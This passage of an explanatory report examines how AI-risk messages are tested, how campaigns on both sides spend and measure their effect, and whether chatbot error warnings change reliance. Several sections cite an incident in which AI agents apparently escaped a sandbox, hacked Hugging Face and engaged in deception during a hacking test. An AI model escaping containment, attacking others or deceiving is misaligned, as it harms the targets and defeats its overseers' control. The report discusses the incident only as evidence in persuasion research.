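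By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two priorities. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the real difference could be somewhat larger or smaller, but expecting extinction seems to have made voters only slightly more likely to prioritize AI.

Avoidance would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if people said "likely" without much thought, saw nothing that a politician could do, or had more urgent problems such as paying for food. The question allowed only two answers, so the headline's "don't care" overstates the result. A fairer test of the theory would compare two messages that differ in a single phrase, one warning that AI could kill everyone and the other that it could permanently take control away from humanity. If fewer people signed a petition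 after the first, the mention of death would be the likely reason.

### A real incident in place of a prediction

Seismic ran its test nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. After the attack, campaigners could describe a real event as well as a prediction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they respond to each part.

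The late July script used warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

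The two rounds don't show whether a real incident persuades people better than a passage about executives, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between them. The July version claimed that AI makes people dumber, which was unpersuasive because people who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber. The August version called AI "dehumanizing" instead, which scored much better. It also acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. More news about the attack had also come out by then. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or the dial scores, so readers can't check the size of its "sizable persuasive effect". It could separate the causes by randomly assigning people to scripts that differ only in whether the passage is about executives or Hugging Face.

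Engagious describes the incident as a model escaping its "sandbox", hacking others and engaging in deception. This description omits the hacking test that the agents were trying to pass. Mentioning the test might make the story less horrifying, but a campaign should test the version it can defend.

Participants in the July round supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, a result that doesn't depend on the comparison. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation", which they associated with bureaucracy. In August, some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. A campaign for such policies may therefore gain more by showing that they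 would work than by convincing people that AI could cause extinction.

### Tests that ask for a probability

Other researchers have measured persuasion more directly by asking people how likely a catastrophe is before and after showing them a message. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (September 2024) describes four such polls with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or take away much of its power, both before and after reading one of eleven arguments.

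In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Part of this may have come from asking people twice, because a decoy among the eleven arguments also raised estimates. AI Impacts introduced the decoy as a reason to fear AI, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. The decoy raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

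The most successful arguments described familiar human processes getting out of control, for instance because change was too fast or people had tools that could cause a catastrophe. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent came next. This ranking is uncertain, since each argument was tested on only about 45 people and some of their answers made little sense. For example, one participant called an argument quite compelling and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

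AI Impacts' first and much smaller poll listed counterarguments under each argument. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, for example, argues that people will build highly capable AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare, then lists the objection that AI may not tend to have bad goals. Of the 40 people polled, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, seven raised it, and 12 did not change it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from later polls, estimates rose overall. A separate poll of 40 people is weak evidence, but a public campaign will always meet opponents, so a test that leaves out their counterarguments probably makes a message look stronger than it is.

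Older, smaller studies reported bigger changes than AI Impacts did. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of such risks, showed news articles and videos to ten groups of 50 Americans and Dutch people. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos worked better than articles. The researchers also classified people as showing either increased awareness or no effect. They counted anyone whose estimate fell as showing no effect, so this measure could not show whether the messages had backfired on anyone. The study had no control group, and people who answer the same question before and after a video can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for.

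Wilson ran a pilot study with 100 people, 20 of them his friends and relatives. Each person read one of four short texts and then said how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. 79% said it had made them more concerned. Wilson takes this to confirm that brief texts can change opinions, but he did not measure participants' concern beforehand. A story about gradually losing control of AI had the highest average rating, and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally had the lowest, but the differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance.

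Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a much longer message in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people came, and 89 answered an anonymous survey both before and after the event.

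Among those 89 people, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Both estimates assumed that companies would carry on largely unimpeded. The table shows how the change depended on what people already knew.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
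| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One person had heard nothing.) Only two of the self-described experts changed their answer, so the fall in the last row means very little. The pattern in the other rows is more convincing, although these people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and began far more worried than the public. There was no control group, and the event may have made it embarrassing to seem unconcerned. The 40 people who answered only the first survey may include some who left because the talk didn't persuade them.

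Counterarguments seemed to cancel the effect in the AI Impacts poll, but they did not at Harvard. Soares could answer each objection in front of the audience, whereas the poll presented the objections last, without replies. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, and the Harvard result gives some reason to try this.

### A randomized test with a petition

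*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on messages about AI and jobs. In the weeks before the US election of November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. Including a group that read none makes it much easier to tell what effect the statements had. The pessimistic statement predicted that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and the balanced one combined the two.

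Afterward, participants said whether politicians should intervene. They could also choose one of three petitions on Change.org, or none. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how the statements changed these shares.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
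| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization. The balanced and optimistic statements did reduce people's willingness to sign, but the pessimistic one, which was the closest to a warning, did not. It persuaded more people that politicians should act without making more people willing to act themselves.

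Even stated willingness to sign overstated how many people signed. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did when they got the link at the end of the survey. The researchers could not match signatures to statements, so the effect of each statement on real signatures is unknown. The gap is a good reason to be cautious about any test that asks people whether a message would make them act, including Seismic's.

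Messages about jobs did best in Seismic's test but did not raise willingness to sign in this study. These results are compatible because Seismic only compared messages with one another. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Mentioning jobs may get people's attention, but a campaign also has to persuade them that the solution is political.

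About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in their policy views. The follow-up was smaller, and an American election and the fall of the German government had taken place in between. Still, reading a short statement once is unlikely to have a lasting effect. A real advertisement might have a weaker effect from the start, because participants in the experiment had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. The experiment also concerned jobs rather than deception or loss of control, and it took place before much of the news that has made AI familiar.

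Toscano and Stone randomly assigned people a description of a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions on AI, then asked whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. On balance, both Trump and Harris voters preferred candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who would limit state regulation of AI. Toscano and Stone warn that people are poor judges of how their vote would change, and liability for harming children is an unusually easy position to support. The result shows that a candidate can adopt that position with little risk, but it doesn't show that doing so would win an election.

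### Whether the messenger matters

Campaigners often cite famous scientists and executives, but there is little evidence that this helps. Musk, Altman and Amodei failed to convince conservatives in July 2026, which may mean that conservatives distrust these men or dislike arguments from authority in general. Distrust is plausible because few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies.

In the AI Impacts polls, the argument from expert opinion did worst, below even the decoy about music. It said that experts give substantial credence, for example 5%, to human extinction. Participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so a reader of the post suspected that the 5% figure had lowered them. Someone who began at 11% would learn that experts were less worried than they were. If this is right, the argument did badly because of the figure it gave, not because it cited experts. Campaigners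 who want to cite experts should first find out what their audience believes.

Wilson also tested a text about experts' views that mentioned a 5% chance. It was neither the most nor the least effective of his four texts, perhaps because he asked people how concerned they were rather than asking them for a probability.

Expert opinion is also harder to summarize than a slogan suggests. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he had invited. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The experts also knew less about the subject than an audience might assume. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals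 would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off.

Toscano and Stone asked voters about five real quotations without naming the speakers. About 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", 44% with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. The result is a poor reason to feature the Pope in an advertisement, because voters didn't know the words were his and a call for moral builders is hard to oppose.

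The Existential Risk Observatory's videos caused similar confusion. One reader noticed that a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking had done especially well and credited his reputation. Another thought that the writer James Barrat, who also appears in the clip, was a very good speaker. To separate the messenger's effect from the message's, researchers need to keep the words the same and change only the name, as Yeo and colleagues did with their clip from *An Inconvenient Truth*.

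### Who ran the tests and where they agree

Many of the people who ran these tests already had a view about how to warn the public or what the law should be.

| Test | Who ran it or paid for it | Their interest in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Seismic Foundation, with Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations | Want to mobilize the public through everyday harms |
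| Engagious | Engagious, which names no client | Was looking for a message that supports safety rules |
| AI Impacts | AI Impacts | Had written up the arguments it tested |
| Existential Risk Observatory | The Observatory itself | Wants to educate the public about extinction risk |
| Wilson | Wilson, who spent $125.71 on recruiting 80 people | Wants to build a mass movement for AI safety |
| Kestin and Soares | Harvard's science division and library and the Harvard Book Store hosted the talk | Soares runs MIRI and co-wrote the book |
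| Battiston and colleagues | The Province of Bolzano in Italy; the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin pays Battiston's salary | Declare no competing interests |
| Toscano and Stone | Institute for Family Studies | Has warned against blocking state AI laws |

Several of these groups found support for what they were already doing. Seismic, which favors talking about everyday harms, found that messages about extinction do badly, while the Observatory and Soares, who talk about extinction, found that such messages change minds. Each chose a measure that suited its own approach, so these results don't necessarily mean that anyone cheated. AI Impacts deserves some extra trust because it reported that an irrelevant argument about music did about as well as its real arguments.

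The test results on extinction messages conflict less than the groups' advice does. A talk about extinction can raise the audience's estimate of the risk by six points, and the same people might still choose a message about jobs if they had to pick one. Seismic's test is more useful for deciding what an advertisement should lead with, but it gives no reason to stop explaining extinction risk to people who came to hear about it.

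Seismic, Engagious and AI Impacts used different methods, but all got better results with dangers people could easily picture, such as a lost job, a real attack on a company and familiar human processes getting out of control. The evidence from Engagious and AI Impacts is weak on its own, but it agrees with the results from Seismic's larger sample.

People who were new to the subject, or unconvinced, also tended to change their minds most. At Harvard, views shifted most among those who had heard only a little about the subject. Most of Engagious's participants were hearing about the Hugging Face attack for the first time. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mainly among people who had been optimistic. A message that works well today may therefore have less effect once most of the public has heard it, so a campaign would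 need to repeat its tests as the news spreads.

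## Running a public campaign and measuring its effect

Researchers running a message test can make sure that people read the message, but campaigners have to buy or earn people's attention and then find out whether the campaign changed anything. In 2025 and 2026, groups on both sides of the argument over AI bought advertisements, sponsored YouTube videos and trained people to make their own. They published more about their spending and audiences than about the effects of their campaigns.

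### Advertisements about AI risk

The Future of Life Institute launched "Protect What's Human" on February 9, 2026, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. News reports call it an $8 million campaign, although *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) says only that the campaign "could spend up to" that amount. About $1.2 million was for television, streaming and online ads in North Carolina, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026).

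The two 60-second advertisements show children riding bikes, farmers in their fields and carpenters cutting wood. One ends with the text "Protect what's human, regulate AI," according to Combs in *'Protect what's human'*. The narration is about work, friendship and raising children, the kind of everyday themes that did best in the tests. Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, wants outsiders to test AI systems before release, much as regulators require for drugs. Viewers can't arrange that, so the institute's *Protect what's human* page offers two easier steps, signing up for alerts and telling family and friends. The institute can later use the alerts to tell people which bill to write to their legislator about.

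In November 2026 MIRI launched a blunter campaign. Its website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. It lists seven things that AI companies have "signed you up for". The first is AI systems that are "already escaping our control", and the site cites the attack on Hugging Face as evidence. MIRI also plans to show a film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York City, according to the LessWrong forum post *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026).

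rcc doubts that the film will persuade newcomers, because it never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten everyone. Most viewers already think human extinction would be bad, so an emotional film about losing everything they love tells them nothing new. Another commenter replied that many people already distrust AI companies and have heard the idea that AI could kill everyone. MIRI could settle this cheaply by showing the film to a few hundred people who know nothing about the subject and asking them what it claims.

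### Paying people who already have an audience

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science series, which received 1.8 million. Many of those viewers would have watched whatever SciShow published that day, so the view count reflects the size of the show's audience, not interest in AI risk.

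Other groups fund or train creators. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 projects since 2025, and its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their work was about AI's impact on society. In July 2026 nearly 60 people moved to a venue in Berkeley for a month-long bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us, which MIRI partly funded. According to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, they lived there rent-free as long as they posted a video of at least 15 seconds every day. The videos could be about almost anything, so a count of videos or views from the bootcamp would be a poor measure of how many people heard a warning.

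Creators can reach people who would never watch an AI researcher. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow who posts on TikTok mainly about AI and work, says her audience is about 70% women and includes people in East Africa and the African diaspora.

The trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc* has had 5.8 million views on YouTube, and people involved in the film direct viewers to a website where they can "demand a seat at the table". In *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!*, Shapira raised a common worry with one of the film's producers and one of its interviewees. He said many people hear the argument and agree with it, but then go home and their concern "kind of dissipates". Al Gore's climate film had the same problem.

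### Anthropic's "hard questions"

In July 2026, Anthropic ran a campaign that both promoted its AI and warned about the technology. A 90-second film called *There's Hope in Hard Questions* ran extensively during the World Cup, according to *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026), a page by STALKR, a company that worked on the film. The film combines photographs with the voices of people asking what AI will do to jobs, communities and human identity. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic asks the public to send in more questions and promises to "publicly track and report" what it does about them.

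Anthropic's film opens on a burning house, and some viewers hated it. TechRadar describes the reactions as mixed and reports that Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, said it felt like satire. Fortune (2026) argues that Anthropic's warnings used to reach mostly engineers, safety researchers, investors and business customers, who took them as a sign of diligence. The same approach may now be turning ordinary users against the company. Fast Company Middle East suggests the hostility had little to do with the film itself, because people who dislike the technology could see anything Anthropic makes as pandering. In Anthropic's own published survey, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

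All of these reactions come from people who chose to comment, and they are not a random sample of those who saw the advertisement. The film's makers may also have hoped for only a modest effect. Marketing Brew's *How do you advertise AI to an increasingly skeptical public?* quotes a strategist at Mother, the agency behind Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, who says some AI campaigns aim only for "a couple notches above apathy".

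In August, Amodei wrote that a "glitzy marketing campaign" with a positive message would not win back trust in AI, but that curing cancer would (quoted in Willison, 2026). By that standard, Anthropic's promise to report its actions matters more than the film, because outsiders can later check whether Anthropic kept it.

### Campaigns against stricter rules

The largest budgets went to elections. The super PAC Leading the Future planned to spend up to $125 million in 2026 on candidates who favor a single national approach to AI regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). It copied a strategy that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024, with advertisements that discuss whatever voters care about and need not mention the industry.

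Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns of this kind. One praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Such ads can help elect allies to Congress without changing anyone's opinion of AI, so a poll about AI would not detect this effect.

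A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter oversight, and Anthropic pledged $20 million to that side. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in a New York primary. That $21.3 million is more than two and a half times the maximum the Future of Life Institute said it might spend in five states. But only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become.

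Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a non-profit that claims more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that by early March the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements that asked people to help America "beat China" by giving their contact details. The advertisements had received 10 to 12 million views, so the group spent about five cents per view and roughly a dollar per claimed supporter. Someone who responds to a patriotic advertisement hasn't necessarily formed a view on AI law, and the same is true of people on mailing lists built by groups that warn about AI.

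### Saying who paid

Hank Green made a paid episode with ControlAI, but The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes a statement in which he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He says he wants his viewers to hear a variety of views, and he has also interviewed critics of AI hype without a sponsor. Even so, viewers who trust him could take the sponsored episode for his own opinion. The word "sponsored" means only that someone paid. A sentence explaining who chose the topic, who approved the script and whether the presenter agrees with the sponsor would be more informative.

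Knowing a sponsor's name doesn't always tell the public who is funding a campaign. Build American AI doesn't have to reveal its donors, and outsiders know of the $500,000 it received from Leading the Future only because federal election records list it. Transformer notes that Public First Action, a non-profit in the opposing Public First network, similarly presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, a company worth $380 billion at the time.

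Support for a creator is harder to see than payment for a video. Someone who spent a month rent-free at a bootcamp funded by MIRI has received something valuable, even if nobody told them what to say. They should mention it when they post about extinction. Fuller disclosure may make some viewers more skeptical, but a campaign that warns people about deception has more to lose than most if a newspaper reveals an undisclosed payment.

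### Asking for a law or a new habit

Most of these campaigns call for government action, but some ask people to protect themselves. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *AI Fools* (2026) describes a campaign about scams that ran throughout April. It recommends that families and coworkers agree on a safe word, so that a scammer with a cloned voice can't pass as someone they know. It also offers a quiz and materials that employers can share with staff. The page reports no measured effect, but the organizers could measure one fairly easily by asking people a month later whether they had agreed on a safe word, or by making harmless fake scam calls to volunteers and counting how many asked for the safe word.

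Laroia and Slaiman propose a "truth" campaign about AI that would pay for advice like this. States would fund it with lawsuit money, which they would put into a "Digital Resilience Fund" after compensating the victims. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for misleading parents about the safety of its products. About 2% of that penalty would pay for a campaign as large as the Future of Life Institute's.

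However, legal remedies usually have to address the harm in the case. A lawsuit about a chatbot that endangered minors could pay for lessons in schools, but probably not for television advertisements about superintelligence. State legislatures could add money or allow broader uses. This is still only a proposal, so it has no results to measure.

Campaigns for new laws are easier to judge when they ask for something specific, because almost any law could satisfy a vague request like "regulate AI". In 2025 more than 60,000 people urged the US Senate to reject a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI safety laws, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, so the campaign got what it asked for. But state officials from both parties had also objected, so nobody can say how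 much the campaign contributed.

ControlAI asks for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence and declines to support measures that don't address extinction, such as a moratorium on data centers. Success would be easy to recognize, but a worldwide ban is hard to achieve. By contrast, people can immediately follow advice such as agreeing on a family safe word, but this won't protect anyone from superintelligence.

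### How much attention a dollar buys

Funders need some way to compare videos, and views are a crude one. Abramovitch, in *Early work on ”GiveWell for AI Safety”*, an attempt to do for AI safety what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health, instead estimates how many minutes people spend watching. He then adjusts the total for quality:

adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × clarity × agreement

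The last three numbers are his own judgments of how influential the viewers are, how well the video conveys an important message, and how closely that message matches the one the funder wants to spread. Dividing by the cost gives adjusted minutes per dollar. He estimates that good AI safety channels achieve 150 to 300. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement in 2025 cost $8 million and reached about 120 million people, which is only about eight minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality.

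The estimates are sensitive to errors in the data and to the assumptions behind them. One creator replied that Abramovitch had undercounted his short videos by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. He put the correct figure at 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, not 18. Abramovitch accepted that his data contained errors but defended his treatment of costs, because he counts unpaid time as a cost for everyone. The creator also objected to the assumption that people watch a third of a typical podcast, since the average for his own most popular podcasts was 12%.

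Even perfect data on watch time wouldn't show whether viewers believed a video or acted on it, which funders can easily forget. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* justifies a paid program for 20 people by citing about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar and calls it "an opportunity for attention arbitrage". A gripping but misleading video would score just as well on that measure.

### From views to policy

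Reach, recall, belief, action and policy are different outcomes, and a campaign can succeed at one and fail at the next. The table gives a published figure for each.

| Outcome | Published figure | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.8 million views of ControlAI's SciShow episode | Whether viewers paid attention to the warning |
| Recall | More than 94% of young people remembered US anti-drug messages each month | Whether remembering them changed anything (they were no less likely to use marijuana) |
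| Belief | More than eight in ten voters back human oversight of AI, in a Future of Life Institute poll | Whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind |
| Action | Over 195,000 messages to elected officials through ControlAI | How many people sent them, and how many would have written anyway |
| Policy | 125 British parliamentarians signed ControlAI's statement | Whether they will vote for a law |

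Readers could easily mistake the poll in the table for a measure of the campaign's effect. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters nationwide on February 19 and 20, ten days after "Protect What's Human" began in five states. The poll doesn't compare those states with others, so it shows voters' opinions but not whether the advertisements affected them.

### Why a poll before and after isn't enough

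Asking people the same question before and after a campaign also picks up changes in opinion caused by the news. Anyone who polled Americans in June 2026 and again in September would have measured the effect of the Hugging Face attack along with that of any campaign run in between.

A campaign can measure its effect better by choosing at random which regions get the advertisements and polling every region before and afterward. Suppose support for independent testing of AI rises from 50% to 55% in the regions with advertisements, and from 50% to 53% in the others. The campaign's estimated effect is then two points, whereas comparing only the before and after polls in the regions with advertisements would have put it at five. The Future of Life Institute picked its five states for its own reasons, but it could still have chosen at random which television markets within them got the advertisements.

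A rise in support of two percentage points would be a good result, though it may sound small. If 40% of people in a region see the advertisement and it changes the minds of one in twenty of them, support in the whole region rises by that amount.

Ordinary polls are too small to detect this. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that the study would find a real effect of a given size four times out of five. With the usual 5% limit on false positives, the number of people needed in each group is about

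(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who agree without and with the campaign. For a rise from 50% to 52%, this is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2496)/0.0004, or about 9,800 people per group. With 1,000 people in each group, the study would detect the rise only about one time in seven. A poll of that size reliably detects only differences of six points or more. Halving the effect to one point raises the requirement fourfold, to about 39,000 people per group.

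The formula assumes that researchers randomly assign each person separately. Online platforms can do this by withholding an advertisement from some users who would otherwise have seen it. Television advertisements reach whole regions at once, and neighbors tend to have similar opinions, so each extra interview in the same region adds less information.

If a campaign ran advertisements in 20 regions and not in 20 others, researchers might interview 500 people in each region. If differences between regions account for just 1% of the variation in people's answers, the 10,000 interviews in each group give only as much precision as about 1,700 independent ones. More interviews in the same regions could not raise that figure above 2,000. Adding regions helps, and so does the poll beforehand, which lets researchers subtract existing differences.

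Researchers should also check whether people remember the advertisements before interpreting a disappointing result. An experiment can't show much about extra advertisements that hardly anyone notices, which was the problem with the randomized test of "truth".

### What ControlAI's results show

The published evidence on ControlAI's work is unusually detailed, though it concerns legislators more than the public. lgonza and a co-author compared the group's work in Britain with eight other campaigns, including several on climate change. Both belong to an organization that works with ControlAI, which they declare as a conflict of interest. By May 2026, 16 months after it began contacting politicians, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures from the British and devolved parliaments. About half of the politicians it met who did not already support the cause signed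 afterward.

Members of the British public sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website tools, and lgonza and the co-author credit these with only five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. The low count doesn't prove that public pressure is useless, because the emails took ControlAI little effort once the tools existed and may have made some politicians more willing to meet. In one of the comparison campaigns, Friends of the Earth got around 200,000 people to write to their representatives about climate change, and Britain passed its Climate Change Act about three and a half years after the campaign began. But that campaign had a coalition of more than 100 organizations behind it.

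ControlAI gathered signatures about twice as fast as Zero Hour, a small climate group that lgonza and the co-author consider its closest equivalent. But the signatures may not be equally valuable. ControlAI's British statement mentions extinction and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which is much milder than the worldwide ban it wants. In March 2026 some members of Parliament proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it by May.

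The success rate in meetings is also hard to interpret, because politicians who agree to meet may already be more sympathetic than those who refuse. ControlAI's small briefing team can't invite everyone at once, so it could choose at random whom to invite first. A few months later, it could compare the share who had signed among everyone invited, including those who declined, with the share among those still waiting.

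## Warnings that AI tools make mistakes

Warnings inside chatbots are usually short, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Their effect on behavior is easier to study than that of an advertisement, which people see in one place and act on in another. Researchers can show the warning to a random half of a group and record who follows the chatbot's next answer. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the chatbot when it is right and not when it is wrong, so it isn't enough for people to follow it less.

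### How researchers measure reliance

In one common study design, people answer a question alone, then see the AI's advice and answer again. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) used this design and counted only cases in which the first answer differed from the advice, since someone who already agrees has no decision to make. Its appropriate reliance ratio is the rate at which people followed right advice divided by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that people followed both equally often, so they weren't telling right advice from wrong.

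Suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. A user follows 90% of both kinds, and when she rejects an answer and works out the question herself, she is right half the time. She gets 72 correct by following the AI and 5 of the 10 she works out herself, for a total of 77. If a warning makes her follow only 70% of both kinds, she gets 56 correct by following the AI and 15 of the 30 she works out herself, for a total of 71. The table adds a third case, in which the warning makes her more selective.

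| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 77 |
| Warning that cuts all following | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 71 |
| Warning that makes her selective | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 81 |

Both warnings would look successful in a study that measured only overreliance, although the first one made her lose six correct answers. With the second, she does slightly better than the AI alone.

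If a user follows right and wrong answers at the same rate f, the AI is right with probability p and she is right with probability q when she works alone, her share of correct answers is

f × p + (1 − f) × q.

Lowering f raises this only if q is greater than p. A warning that makes people follow the AI less often, whether it is right or wrong, therefore helps only those who are more accurate than the AI. Checking can make a user more accurate than the AI. If she looked up the 30 answers she rejected and got 95% of them right, she would finish with about 84 correct, but she would have to do 30 searches.

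By the same formula, a blunt warning does more harm as AI improves. If a warning makes this user follow the AI 70% of the time instead of 90%, the user loses no correct answers when the AI is right half the time, six per 100 questions when it is right 80% of the time, and nine when it is right 95% of the time. In several of the main experiments, the advice people saw was wrong about half the time, so blunt warnings appeared less harmful than they would with a more accurate chatbot.

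Counting correct answers gives every mistake equal weight. A doctor might accept several extra small mistakes to avoid one dangerous prescription. Bo and colleagues argue that designers should decide which kind of error matters more in each setting.

### A standing disclaimer

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 Americans online. Each answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, with a small bonus for correct answers. A control group saw unaltered advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A second group saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their own problem. A third group saw the advice with some words highlighted, and a fourth saw an indirect answer.

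On the logic questions, the reminder made people less likely to follow wrong advice without making them less likely to follow right advice. They followed 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 56% in the control group, and 71% of the right advice, compared with 66%. The ratio of the right-advice rate to the wrong-advice rate rose from 1.17 to 1.62, and neither of the other two changes improved it significantly.

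This is encouraging but thin evidence for disclaimers. The result had a P value of 0.04 and was one of 36 comparisons with the control group. Even if nothing had worked, we would expect about two of the 36 to pass the 5% threshold by chance. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars. People also saw it only four times, so they had little time to get used to it, and Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last.

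Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a prominent version of ChatGPT's warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three fictional patients and then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for a different diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

The title overstates the result. The estimate was so imprecise that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a change. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people had given advice in earlier research, so the warning had little room to reduce their reliance on it. Most importantly, the researchers deliberately made every case ambiguous, so the trial can show whether students followed the advice but not whether they were right to.

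Making a disclaimer more visible may not help much either. In *The Transparency Trap*, a small exploratory study by a high-school student, 52 people rated short passages with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner at the top, or with no disclaimer (Todkar, 2026). Placement had no significant effect on how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them. But those who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, only slightly below the 3.40 for bold type, so the ratings are a poor measure of real influence.

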